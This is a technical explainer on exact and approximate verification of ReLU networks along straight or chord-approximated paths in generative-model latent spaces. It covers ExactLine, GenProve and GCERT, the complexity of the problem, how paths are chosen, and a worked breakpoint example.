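# Exact and approximate analysis of neural networks along latent interpolation paths

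## Neural networks, generators and questions about a whole line of inputs

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove how a trained network behaves, whereas ordinary practice is to test it. Most work in the field deals with tiny disturbances, for example by proving that a classifier's answer cannot change when every pixel of a photograph varies slightly. Around 2020 a few researchers turned to changes that a person can see, such as a head turning or a face gaining a mustache. They describe the change as a straight line between two points in the input space of an image-generating network, and they prove what happens at every point on that line. Restricting the input to a line makes the proofs far tighter, but each proof covers very few inputs.

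### ReLU networks

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, Ax + b, to its input vector x, where A is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases, and then applies an activation function to the result. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a ReLU network as one whose activation functions are either the identity, which changes nothing, or the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces each negative component with zero. The convolutional layers common in image networks fit this definition because a convolution is an affine map in which many of the weights are zero.

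A single ReLU neuron with one input, weight 2 and bias −1 computes max(2x − 1, 0), which is zero up to x = 1/2 and then rises with slope 2, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a kink. Adding such functions together, or feeding one into another, can produce more kinks but never a curve, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into finitely many linear regions, and the network is a single affine map on each. That map depends only on which neurons are on, meaning positive before the ReLU.

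Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, give a small example that will be useful again below. Their network has one input and three ReLU neurons, and it computes

f(x) = max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0).

Between −1 and 0 only the third neuron is on, and f(x) = x. Between 0 and 1 only the second is on, and f(x) = −x. Between 1 and 2 the first and second are both on and their slopes cancel, so f(x) = −1. The breakpoints, where a neuron switches on or off, are 0 and 1. They divide the interval from −1 to 2 into three pieces.

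### Encoder, generator and latent space

A 64 by 64 face photograph has 4,096 pixels, and nearly all ways of filling them in look like noise. An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learns much shorter descriptions of real images. The encoder maps an image to a short vector, and the decoder maps the vector back to an image as close as possible to the original. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. Once trained, the decoder can also turn vectors that didn't come from any photograph into images, and is then called a generator. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) used latent spaces of 32 and 64 dimensions for celebrity photographs of this size.

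Their leading example starts from a photograph of a head turned to one side, together with its mirror image, in which the head faces the other way. The encoder maps the two pictures to latent vectors e₁ and e₂. The straight path between them consists of the points

e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α running from 0 to 1.

At α = 0 the generator reconstructs the original photograph, and at α = 1 it reconstructs the mirror image. In between, if training has gone well, it produces the same head at intermediate angles. Averaging the two photographs pixel by pixel would instead produce a double exposure with two half-transparent faces. The generator thus maps the straight line in latent space to a curve in the space of images, and this curve follows the turning of the head. This behavior has been observed in certain trained generators, but no theorem guarantees that the image at α = 0.37, for example, shows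 a plausible head. A proof about the path therefore covers the images the generator actually produces, whether or not they show plausible heads.

Suppose a second network, an attribute detector, takes a picture and returns a score for "bald", with a positive score meaning yes. Turning the head doesn't change whether a person is bald, so the detector's answer should stay the same along the whole path. If the generator and detector are both ReLU networks, composing them gives a larger ReLU network that maps a latent vector to the score. Checking the detector's consistency then means checking whether this piecewise-linear function keeps the same sign along a line segment in latent space.

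### What a proof has to establish

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The question is whether every input in X gives an output in Y (f(X) ⊆ Y). For the head, X is the path and Y is the set of scores with the right sign.

Testing can answer this question only in the negative. One bad point refutes the property, but a thousand good points leave infinitely many others unexamined, and a ReLU network has no trouble hiding something between them. The combination

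max(x − c + ε, 0) − 2·max(x − c, 0) + max(x − c − ε, 0)

is zero everywhere except within a distance ε of the point c, where it forms a small tent. A network with such a term inside it agrees with a harmless network on every sample that misses the tent, however narrow the tent is.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, studied a network from the ACAS Xu family, which advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They varied the distance to an oncoming plane and computed the network's advice at every point on the resulting line. They found an interval of "strong left" in the middle of a stretch where the network recommended a weak left turn. Their plot from finitely many samples did not show this interval. A denser set of samples might well have caught it, but nobody can tell beforehand what density is enough.

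A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. A verifier that returns "not proved" for every property is sound but useless. One that tests a thousand points and then reports a proof is unsound, even if it is usually right. Sound but incomplete verifiers are common. When one returns "not proved", the network may violate the property somewhere, or the analysis may only have been too coarse to show that the property holds.

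### Pushing sets through the layers

Verifiers that work on infinite sets of inputs usually proceed one layer at a time. They start with a set A₀ that contains X, then compute a set A₁ that contains everything the first layer can produce from A₀, a set A₂ that contains everything the second layer can produce from A₁, and so on to the last layer. The final set contains every actual output, so if it lies inside Y, the property holds. This is true even when the sets are larger than necessary, so a verifier can use relaxation, which replaces a set with a larger one that is easier to store and propagate. However, relaxation can make the final set extend outside Y even when every actual output lies inside Y.

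The simplest sets to propagate are boxes. A box gives only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, and interval arithmetic carries these bounds from layer to layer. On the one-input network above, with x between −1 and 2, the three quantities x − 1, x and −x range over [−2, 1], [−1, 2] and [−2, 1]. After the ReLU, the ranges are [0, 1], [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The output subtracts the second and third values from the first, so box analysis bounds f(x) between −3 and 1. The true range is [−1, 0], so f(x) is always below 0.5, but box analysis cannot prove this. Its bounds are loose because a box does not represent how neurons depend on one another, and so it allows x and −x to be large at the same time.

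Zonotopes can keep some of the relations between coordinates that boxes lose. A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding to a fixed centre multiples, each between −1 and 1, of a fixed list of vectors. Every box is a zonotope, and so is a slanted line segment. An affine map turns a zonotope into another zonotope with no loss of precision. In the example, the triples (x − 1, x, −x) form a slanted segment, which a zonotope with a single vector represents exactly, whereas the smallest box around the segment contains (1, 2, 1), a triple that no x produces. Precision is lost at the ReLU, which bends the segment, because the next zonotope has to be big enough to cover the bend.

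Boxes and zonotopes are convex, meaning that they contain the whole straight segment between any two of their points. Many fast verifiers use convex relaxations, which replace the set of values that can really occur with a convex set containing it. These relaxations are a poor fit for pictures of a turning head, because a convex set that contains the first and last pictures must also contain a double exposure of the two.

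In the small example, the three pieces have endpoints −1, 0, 1 and 2, where the network takes the values −1, 0, −1 and −1. The network is linear on each piece, so its output there stays between the values at the two ends. These four evaluations therefore prove that f(x) stays between −1 and 0 on the entire interval. Four arbitrary samples would not prove this, because the function could change direction between them.

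### Why the general problem is hard, and what one dimension buys

Applying the same method to every input of a large network is infeasible in the worst case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that solved every instance quickly could also quickly solve many famous problems with no known fast algorithm. Bollig presents a proof that starts from 3SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is something like "X₁ or X₂ or X₃". Each variable Xᵢ gets its own network input rᵢ, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − max(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃, 0) is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. With k clauses, the sum of these expressions reaches k exactly when all the clauses hold. Further neurons compute max(r − 0.5, 0) + max(0.5 − r, 0) − 0.5 for each input, which is zero only at r = 0 and r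 = 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out values in between. Deciding whether the network can output k while these extra outputs are zero therefore solves the 3SAT problem.

Reachability is the question of whether some input gives a certain output. The early proofs that it is NP-complete contained flaws, which *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks (2022)* points out and repairs. The negation of reachability is the question of whether all inputs give acceptable outputs. Bollig classes it as coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for negated questions. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (2024)*, it is already coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

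General-purpose verifiers must therefore give something up, usually speed or completeness. A yearly competition compares their scalability and speed on standard benchmarks and hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round.

Earlier work had mostly kept high-dimensional input sets and traded precision against speed. In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur proposed reducing the dimension of the input set instead, which can give both precision and speed. On a line, the relevant regions are intervals, each with two endpoints, and an exact analysis only has to find those endpoints in order.

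*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound that shows the size of the gain. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of linear regions grows at most in proportion to n raised to the power h·d. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, that expression is 10,000 for one input and 10²⁰ for five. Both figures are worst cases, and trained networks may have far fewer regions. For a fixed number of layers, the one-dimensional problem takes polynomial time, and each added input dimension multiplies the bound by n raised to the power h.

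Froese and colleagues also prove that the problem remains NP-hard with a single input if the network may be arbitrarily deep. The 3SAT proof above needs one input per variable, but a line provides only one input. Their construction instead encodes the choices in the digits of a single number and uses successive hidden layers to extract those digits. Whether trained generators come near this worst case is an empirical question.

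The other limitation is coverage, which no algorithm can improve, because a line segment has no volume in a 32-dimensional latent space. A proof about the path from one photograph to its mirror image covers that whole path, but it doesn't cover another person's head or a slightly different path between the same two pictures.

### Three methods

ExactLine came first, in a 2019 paper by Sotoudeh and Thakur. Given a piecewise-linear network and a line segment, it computes all the pieces of the segment on which the network is affine. In 2021 they extended the approach from lines to two-dimensional input sets with their tool SyReNN.

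Mirman, Gehr and Vechev at ETH Zurich followed with ApproxLine in April 2020. It carries a mixture of line segments and boxes through the layers, which saves memory, and it can also compute guaranteed bounds on the share of the path where a property holds. Hanspal (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*, explains that ApproxLine uses boxes because pushing a segment through any decoder good enough to be useful is computationally demanding.

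Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) presented the successor, GenProve, in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* at the programming-languages conference PLDI. GenProve gives both kinds of sound guarantee, for the whole path or for a share of it, and handles visible changes such as age, hair colour and head orientation.

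## Choosing the path and stating the property

Before running ExactLine or GenProve, an analyst must choose the two endpoints, decide which network to judge, and write down what should hold along the path. A poor choice causes no error message. The proof still completes, but it may establish something other than what readers think it does.

### Endpoints

For their speed tests, Mirman and colleagues joined the encodings of photographs from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity pictures labeled for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "eyeglasses". They used 100 pairs of pictures, each showing the same celebrity with all 40 labels matching. If a man is bald in both pictures, every face on the path between them should be bald too.

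When only one photograph is available, its mirror image can serve as the second endpoint, as in the turning-head example above. None of the 40 labels concerns pose, so all of them should stay constant along this path. But mirroring also flips the hair parting, lighting and background, so these must change along the path too.

A path can also start at the encoding of one photograph and follow a fixed attribute vector. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, obtained such vectors by encoding every image in a labelled collection and subtracting one average from another:

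m = (mean encoding of images with the attribute) − (mean encoding of images without it).

Mirman and colleagues used 80,000 training images to compute m for "mustache", the average encoding of faces with a mustache minus the average encoding of faces without one. Their path runs from n_E(o), the encoding of a photograph o, to n_E(o) + 2m, which was not produced by encoding a photograph.

An attribute vector picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups of images. Larsen and colleagues noticed that their mustache vector also made faces more male, because nearly everyone with a mustache in CelebA is a man. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) found the same problem with smiles. By White's counts, about 40% of the CelebA pictures labelled male show a smile, against 53% of the others, and this modest imbalance was enough that removing a smile made a face visibly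 more masculine. White duplicated images until smiles were equally common in both groups, then recomputed the averages. For blur, White avoided human labels by blurring a set of images with a filter and taking the difference between the mean encodings before and after. This method removes accidental correlations, but it works only for changes that a program can make.

In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) used attribute vectors to state a fairness requirement, for example that people who differ only in skin tone should receive the same classification. Their path extends in both directions from z, the encoding of a person's photograph, through the points z + t·a with |t| ≤ ε, where a is the attribute vector and ε limits the strength of the change. They tried four ways of computing a, one of which trains a linear classifier to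 recognize the attribute from latent vectors and takes the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary. In their scheme, a regulator defines which people count as similar by fixing the generator, a and ε.

They also note that the image at α = 0 is only a reconstruction, so a proof about the path doesn't cover the original photograph. Running the classifier once on the original covers that single image. Peychev and colleagues avoided the problem by using Glow, a reversible generator whose decoder returns exactly the image that went into the encoder, but its latent space has as many dimensions as the image. Glow is also not piecewise linear, so ExactLine doesn't apply to it. Peychev and colleagues used random sampling instead, which gives guarantees that hold with high probability.

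### Which network is on trial

The analysis runs on the generator and the detector joined together, so its result applies to the pair. Mirman and colleagues point out that someone who trusts either one can use the result to check the other. Someone who trusts neither can still use it to measure whether the two agree.

Suppose the "bald" score turns negative at α = 0.4. Either the generator has given the man hair, or the detector has misclassified a bald head. A person can usually tell which by looking at the picture. A successful proof is harder to interpret, because two errors can cancel if the generator adds hair and the detector still classifies the man as bald. Consistency along the whole path therefore doesn't establish that either network is right.

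A failed proof about a classifier can also provide information about the generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes a learned generator in its specification of realistic changes, such as changes in a camera's operating conditions, and notes that a failure may point to inputs on which the generator needs more training data.

One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe tests an image generator. The generator receives a distance and some latent variables, and it should produce an image of a vehicle at that distance in front of a car's camera. A second network uses the image to estimate the distance, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The allowed inputs are small ranges of the distance and the latent variables, not a segment. Only the second network measures the distance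 in the image, so an error in its estimates would be attributed to the generator.

The reverse happens when a generator only stands in for a camera and the network under test is a controller. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) compared such a generator with a deterministic image model. The generator's latent variables had no clear meaning, and varying them added noise to parts of the background that don't matter for control. With the same verification tool, the generator's robustness intervals were 1.9 to 69 times wider, and most of the extra width did not come from the controller. Restricting the latent variables to a chosen path is one way to keep this irrelevant variation out of the specification.

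### For all points, or for a share of them

The strictest claim is that the detector gives the right answer at every point of the path, so an error on a millionth of the path is enough to refute it. A weaker claim is that the answer is right on at least a given share, such as 95%. To measure the share, Mirman and colleagues define attribute consistency:

Cᵢ(e₁, e₂) = Pr[ sign n_A(n_D(e))ᵢ = t ], with e uniform on the segment from e₁ to e₂ and t = sign n_A(n_D(e₁))ᵢ.

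Here n_D is the generator, n_A is the detector, and i is the attribute's index. Cᵢ is the fraction of the path on which the detector gives the same answer as at the start.

The target t comes from the detector's output at e₁ rather than the dataset label, so a detector that wrongly classifies a man as bald along the whole path still has a perfect consistency of 1. For the mustache path, Mirman and colleagues used the label as the target instead, so such an error lowers the consistency.

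Swapping the endpoints can also change the consistency. If the detector outputs "bald" from α = 0 to 0.3 and "not bald" from there on, the consistency is 0.3. With the endpoints swapped, it is 0.7. The two values are equal only when the detector has the same output at both ends or when each output covers half the path.

Mirman and colleagues also average Cᵢ over all attributes and pairs of images. An average of 0.95 over 40 attributes could mean that each attribute fails on 5% of the path, or that 38 never fail and the other two fail from just after the start, so someone who cares about a particular attribute needs a separate figure for that attribute.

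Even a share of exactly 1 is slightly weaker than the claim about all points. The score can touch zero at an isolated point, where the detector no longer reports the attribute, but the share is still 1 because a single point has no length.

### What "uniform on the path" means

In the definition of attribute consistency, "uniform" refers to the latent parameter α, so every tenth of the latent segment counts equally, however much the picture changes there. The generator is affine on each piece of the path, so the pixels change at a constant rate within a piece, but this rate can differ greatly from one piece to the next.

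On a path with two pieces, the image might move 10 units in pixel space from α = 0 to 0.9 and 30 units from 0.9 to 1. If the detector is right on the whole first piece and wrong on the whole second piece, the consistency is 0.9, although three quarters of the change in the picture happens where the detector is wrong. An analyst who has the exact pieces could also weight each one by its length in pixel space and report the resulting share. Pixel distance is a crude measure of what people see, so neither figure gives the share of head angles at which the detector works.

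The uniform distribution on a path also differs from the distribution that the generator was trained on. Developers commonly train generators on latent vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution, whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Such a vector has probability zero of landing on any particular segment, so a consistency of 0.95 is not the probability that the detector handles a randomly generated face correctly. In high dimensions, much of a straight path can also run through regions where Gaussian vectors almost never fall.

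### Straight and curved paths

The squared norm of a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions is a sum of d squared coordinates, each with an average of 1, so the norm is close to √d. In 64 dimensions the norm is near 8, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging two independent vectors halves the variance of each coordinate, so the norm of their midpoint is near √32, or about 5.7. Only about three in ten thousand Gaussian vectors lie that close to the origin.

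The gap between the usual norm and the norm at the midpoint is about 0.41·√d standard deviations. For the face generators, the gap is 2.3 standard deviations in 32 dimensions and 3.3 in 64. In White's 100-dimensional example, the norm falls from 10 to 7, a gap of over four standard deviations. *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) examined an animal-face autoencoder with 1,024 latent dimensions and found squared norms concentrated around 1,024, as the theory predicts. The gap there would be about 13 standard deviations.

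Interpolating along straight paths can severely degrade images. White showed weak images at the middle of these paths, and *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) describes washed-out images that lack detail. Training with a different latent distribution does little to help. *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) shows that points on straight paths cannot follow the original latent distribution if it has a finite mean, as all the usual ones do.

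The dip may be much smaller for encodings of related photographs, because they are not independent random vectors. For two vectors of norm r at an angle θ, the midpoint has norm r·cos(θ/2). With r = 8, an angle of 90 degrees gives 5.7, but an angle of 40 degrees gives 7.5. An analyst can compute the norms along a proposed path in a moment, and should do so before starting a proof that takes hours.

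White's alternative is spherical interpolation, or slerp, which follows an arc around the origin:

slerp(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) / sin θ]·z₁ + [sin(αθ) / sin θ]·z₂.

If z₁ and z₂ have the same norm, every point on the arc has that norm too, and equal steps in α turn the vector through equal angles. On a straight path, the vector turns faster in the middle. When the endpoints are 90 degrees apart, the middle half of the segment covers 59% of the turn. This affects what a share of the path means, because *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) finds that the decoder is less sensitive to changes in the latent vector's norm than to changes in its direction.

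ExactLine and GenProve need straight segments, so they cannot take an arc as input. An analyst can replace the arc with n chords, short straight segments whose endpoints lie on it. The greatest distance between the arc and the chords is

r·(1 − cos(θ/2n)).

For a 90-degree arc of radius 8, a single chord deviates by up to 2.3. Nine chords of 10 degrees each deviate by at most about 0.03, and doubling their number cuts the deviation to a quarter. The nine chords have a total length of 12.6, against 11.3 for the single chord. If breakpoints are about equally dense along both paths, the longer path has only about 11% more pieces, plus the eight joints.

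The resulting proof covers only the chords, not the arc. Covering the arc would require input sets with some thickness, which loses the advantage of analyzing a one-dimensional set. For most purposes the analyst can define the path as the chain of chords, since the exact arc is no more meaningful than a line 0.03 away from it.

When the endpoints have different norms, slerp can overshoot both, so *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* drops it. Another correction divides each point of the straight path by √((1 − α)² + α²). According to *Revisiting Latent-Space Interpolation via a Quantitative Evaluation Framework* (2021), this preserves the Gaussian distribution when the endpoints are independent. The resulting path is also curved, so it too must be approximated by chords.

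A latent vector with a suitable norm can still produce an implausible image. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) gave two large image generators a vector with all coordinates equal, scaled to the most likely norm, and neither produced a sensible image. They also found that the encoding of a real photograph can reproduce the photograph well and still look nothing like a Gaussian sample. Paths between such encodings often contained poor images. Rejecting endpoints that failed a standard statistical test for normality removed many of these paths. The same test takes little compute for a small autoencoder, but with only 32 or 64 coordinates it will detect only large departures from normality.

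### When a segment stands for one kind of change

A path can stay within well-trained parts of the latent space and still change the image more than intended. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), which presents the GCERT framework, Yuan, Wang and Su represent changes such as rotation or a new artistic style as directions in latent space. They argue that in an ordinary generator, the image can change arbitrarily as the latent vector moves, so a segment from an original image to a changed one may contain images that aren't part of the intended change. This criticism applies to GenProve, which takes the two endpoints as given and doesn't restrict what the generator produces between them.

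Yuan and colleagues set two requirements. Independence means that moving from z to z′ alters only the intended property. Continuity means that the image changes continuously with z, which they enforce by bounding the norm of the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of its rates of change. In symbols, such a bound gives

d₂(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C·d₁(z, z′),

where G is the generator, d₁ measures distance between latent vectors, d₂ measures distance between images, and C is a constant.

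Rotation by up to 30 degrees shows how the requirements work together. If independence holds perfectly, every image on the segment is the original rotated by some angle. If this angle also varies continuously from 0 to 30 degrees, the segment contains every rotation in between. Proving a property for the segment then proves it for all rotations in that range.

The criticism is right that people are likely to read too much into a GenProve result. The path to a mirror image also moves the hair parting, and a mustache vector can also make a face look more male, so a proof on either path doesn't isolate the effect of head angle or mustaches. The criticism doesn't affect soundness, though, because GenProve's formal claim covers only the images the generator produces on the path.

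GCERT's own requirements are hard to guarantee. Every ReLU generator already satisfies the inequality above for some C, since it consists of finitely many affine maps that join without jumps. The inequality is informative only when C is small, but a small C can favor the wrong images. If d₂ measures pixel differences, the path between two images with the smallest maximum rate of change is a plain cross-fade, which passes through the double exposure described earlier. The continuity requirement therefore doesn't rule out double exposures, so the independence requirement has to.

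Yuan and colleagues make the directions for different changes orthogonal to try to make the changes independent. If g is a unit vector for "male", subtracting (m·g)g from a mustache vector m leaves a direction with no component along g. The face may still become more masculine further along the path, because the generator is not linear.

Yuan and colleagues report that training images rotated by 30 degrees are enough to enable all smaller rotations, which they attribute to continuity. Their measurements address whether the images in between are rotations; the inequality does not establish this. Anyone can check a rotation by turning the original photograph with ordinary software and comparing the results, but aging has no such reference. GCERT therefore gives a better reason to read a segment as one named change, provided the analyst can control how the generator is trained. If the generator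 is already trained, often only the narrower GenProve claim is available.

More recent methods for finding directions could supply better paths. *CASL* (2026) looks inside diffusion models for directions that each match one human concept, and tests each direction by measuring the effect of moving along it. Such tests support the claim that a direction matches its concept, but they don't prove that a property holds at every point along the direction.

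Other researchers have used whole regions of latent space as inputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) groups the encodings of driving images by control action and encloses the groups in convex polytopes. The verifier then checks the decoder and the controller together on each polytope. A region covers far more inputs than a segment, but it becomes hard to verify as the latent dimension grows. In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026), a study of networks that transmit short latent vectors instead of full data, the verifier proved half of the properties with 16 latent dimensions, 13 with 32, and one with 64.

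## Splitting the path exactly into linear pieces

Once an analyst has chosen the endpoints, the network and the property, ExactLine can compute the network's output at every point of the path. It stores the output at each breakpoint, and linear interpolation gives the output between breakpoints.

### The definition

Sotoudeh and Thakur call a list of points (P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ) a linear partitioning of a network f on the segment from Q to R if it meets three conditions:

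1. The list starts at Q and ends at R.
2. The segments between consecutive points cover the whole path, and neighboring segments share only an endpoint.
3. On each segment from Pᵢ to Pᵢ₊₁, f agrees with a single affine map Aᵢ.

The definition requires only that Aᵢ exists. Nobody has to compute it, because an affine map preserves proportions along a line:

f((1 − β)Pᵢ + βPᵢ₊₁) = (1 − β)·f(Pᵢ) + β·f(Pᵢ₊₁), with β running from 0 to 1.

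The outputs at the two ends of a piece therefore determine every output in between, so storing the outputs at the breakpoints takes much less space than storing every Aᵢ. For a generator with 32 latent dimensions and 4,096 outputs, the matrix of each Aᵢ has 131,072 entries, while the image at a breakpoint has 4,096.

### Breakpoints in a single layer

An affine layer adds no breakpoints because it maps a straight segment to a straight segment, so the list (Q, R) is already a linear partitioning. Fully connected and convolutional layers are affine, as is batch normalization in a trained network, which rescales each value by fixed amounts.

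A ReLU layer adds a breakpoint wherever a coordinate crosses zero. Along the segment, coordinate i has the value Qᵢ + β(Rᵢ − Qᵢ). This expression is linear in β, so unless it is constant it is zero exactly once, at

β = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ).

Between two consecutive crossings, no coordinate changes sign, so the ReLU keeps a fixed set of coordinates and sets the others to zero, which is an affine map.

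The formula also returns crossings that lie on the line through Q and R but outside the segment, and it divides by zero when Qᵢ = Rᵢ. In code, comparing the signs of Qᵢ and Rᵢ first avoids both problems. If the signs are opposite, β is well defined and lies strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise the neuron adds no breakpoint inside the segment.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the rule with an invented loan network. Its inputs are an applicant's age and income in thousands of dollars, and its outputs are an approval score and an extra premium:

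score = ReLU(−1.7·age + income + 3)

premium = ReLU(2·age − 1.3·income + 3)

An applicant who earns $30,000 at age 20 expects a steady rise to $50,000 at age 30. Before the ReLU, the score and premium go from (−1, 4) to (2, −2). The score crosses zero at β = 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3 and the premium at β = −4/(−2 − 4) = 2/3. After the ReLU, the score is therefore zero until the applicant is 23 years and four months old, and the premium is zero from 26 years and eight months on. These two ages split the decade into three linear pieces.

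A MaxPool layer takes small groups of entries, called windows, and outputs the largest entry of each. It adds a breakpoint wherever a different entry becomes the largest. If entry m is the largest at the start, entry i catches up with it at

β = (Qᵢ − Qₘ) / ((Rₘ − Qₘ) − (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)).

The algorithm computes this ratio for every other entry in the window and moves to the smallest ratio ahead of the current position. It adds a breakpoint there, makes the overtaking entry the new m, and repeats until no entry overtakes m before R. For example, if a window runs from (3, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 4), the middle entry overtakes the first at β = 1/3, and the last overtakes the middle at β = 1/2. The first and last entries are equal at β = 3/7, but this adds no breakpoint because the middle entry is larger there.

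The published pseudocode can make an error when two entries overtake m at the same point, because it picks the one with the lower index even if the other is rising faster. With the entries 1, 0.5 + β, 2β and 6β − 3, the second and third both reach 1 at β = 0.5, and the third is then the largest until the fourth overtakes it at 0.75. The pseudocode follows the second entry instead and puts the last breakpoint at 0.7, so its final piece contains a kink. Choosing the fastest-rising of the tied entries, both at Q and at later breakpoints, fixes this. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks.

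When a ReLU follows a MaxPool, an implementation can skip any point where a different entry becomes the largest while the maximum is negative, because the ReLU outputs zero on both sides of that point.

Other piecewise-linear layers can be handled in much the same way. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact splitting algorithm for any activation function with finitely many kinks. For a kink at c, coordinate i adds a breakpoint at β = (c − Qᵢ)/(Rᵢ − Qᵢ) if c lies between Qᵢ and Rᵢ. Smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid have no affine pieces, so ExactLine cannot handle them inside a network. But the analyst can remove a sigmoid applied to the final score and check the score's sign instead, because the sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when the score is positive.

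### From one layer to the whole network

The first ReLU layer turns the straight path into a chain of connected straight segments, so the same rules apply to each segment at the next layer. ExactLine only has to track where each new breakpoint lies on the original path.

An implementation can keep a sorted list of pairs (α, v), where α is a position on the path from 0 to 1 and v is the vector of neuron values there. For a network of affine and ReLU layers, the algorithm is as follows:

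1. Start with the two pairs (0, Q) and (1, R).
2. At an affine layer, replace every v with Av + b.
3. At a ReLU layer, go through all neighboring pairs (α, v) and (α′, v′). For each coordinate i in which v and v′ have opposite signs, compute β = −vᵢ/(v′ᵢ − vᵢ) and insert the pair (α + β(α′ − α), v + β(v′ − v)). Sort the new pairs by α and remove duplicates.
4. Only then apply the ReLU to every v in the list.
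5. After the last layer, the list contains the positions of all breakpoints and the network's output at each of them.

Steps 3 and 4 must come in this order. If a coordinate runs from −1 to 2, its value at β = 1/3 is 0. Interpolating after the ReLU, between 0 and 2, would give 2/3.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the resulting list is a linear partitioning. On each final piece, the earlier layers act as one affine map, and the next layer acts as another on their output. The composition of two affine maps is affine, so by induction the whole network is affine on each piece.

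Their implementation also records which layer introduced each breakpoint. When the network is a generator followed by a detector, this shows whether a breakpoint comes from the generator producing the image or from the detector processing it.

Qi and colleagues instead store the neuron values on each interval as an affine function of the path parameter, with an intercept and a slope for every neuron. Both versions find the same breakpoints, but this one needs 2n vectors for n pieces, while storing shared endpoints needs only n + 1. Since no piece affects any other, a program can also push one part of the path through the whole network before starting on the next, which helps when memory is limited.

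### A complete example

Take a generator with one latent variable z and two pixels,

g(z) = (ReLU(z), ReLU(1 − z)),

and a classifier that computes the score

s = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

from the pixels x₁ and x₂. The path runs from z = −1 to z = 2, and the property is that s is positive.

The generator's affine layer maps z to (z, 1 − z), so its output runs from (−1, 2) to (2, −1). The first coordinate crosses zero at z = 0, one third of the way along the path, and the second at z = 1, two thirds of the way along. After the ReLU, the path consists of three line segments joining (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0) in order.

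The classifier's affine layer computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, which equals −2.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 at these corners. The sign changes only between z = 0 and z = 1, at

β = 1.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.75.

This is a position within the piece, which runs from α = 1/3 to α = 2/3. On the whole path, the new breakpoint lies at α = 1/3 + 0.75·(1/3) = 7/12, where z = 0.75. The complete list is:

| z | Position α | Image (x₁, x₂) | x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | Score s |
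|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | (0, 2) | −2.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 7/12 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | (2, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The breakpoints are 0, 0.75 and 1. On the last piece the score falls linearly from 0.5 to −0.5, so it reaches zero halfway, at z = 1.5. This point is a decision boundary but not a breakpoint, because no neuron switches there. The property holds from −1 up to 1.5, which is 2.5 of the path's 3 units, or five sixths.

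### Pieces that collapse to a point

The classifier's ReLU outputs zero between z = −1 and z = 0.75, so two pieces of the path collapse to a single value at that layer. This happens often in ReLU networks, and it breaks the formula in Sotoudeh and Thakur's composition theorem. The formula finds the position of a new breakpoint y by dividing y − g(Pᵢ) by g(Pᵢ₊₁) − g(Pᵢ), where g now stands for the layers so far. On a collapsed piece, both differences are zero, so the quotient is undefined.

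The theorem assumes that g(Q) and g(R) differ, but pieces of the path can still collapse. In the example, the ReLU outputs 0 at the start of the path and 1.5 at the end, yet two pieces in between have collapsed. The proof correctly handles each piece separately, keeping a collapsed piece in the list and adding no breakpoints to it in later layers. The list algorithm above needs no special case for collapsed pieces, because two equal vectors have no coordinates with opposite signs.

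A program must not delete collapsed pieces to save space, because they still take up part of the path. In the example, they cover 7/12 of it, and without them the property would appear to hold on 3/5 of the path instead of 5/6.

### Why checking the endpoints is enough

Suppose the set Y of acceptable outputs is a convex polytope, meaning it contains exactly the points y that satisfy a finite list of inequalities c·y ≤ d. Then f maps the whole path into Y exactly when it maps every point in ExactLine's list into Y.

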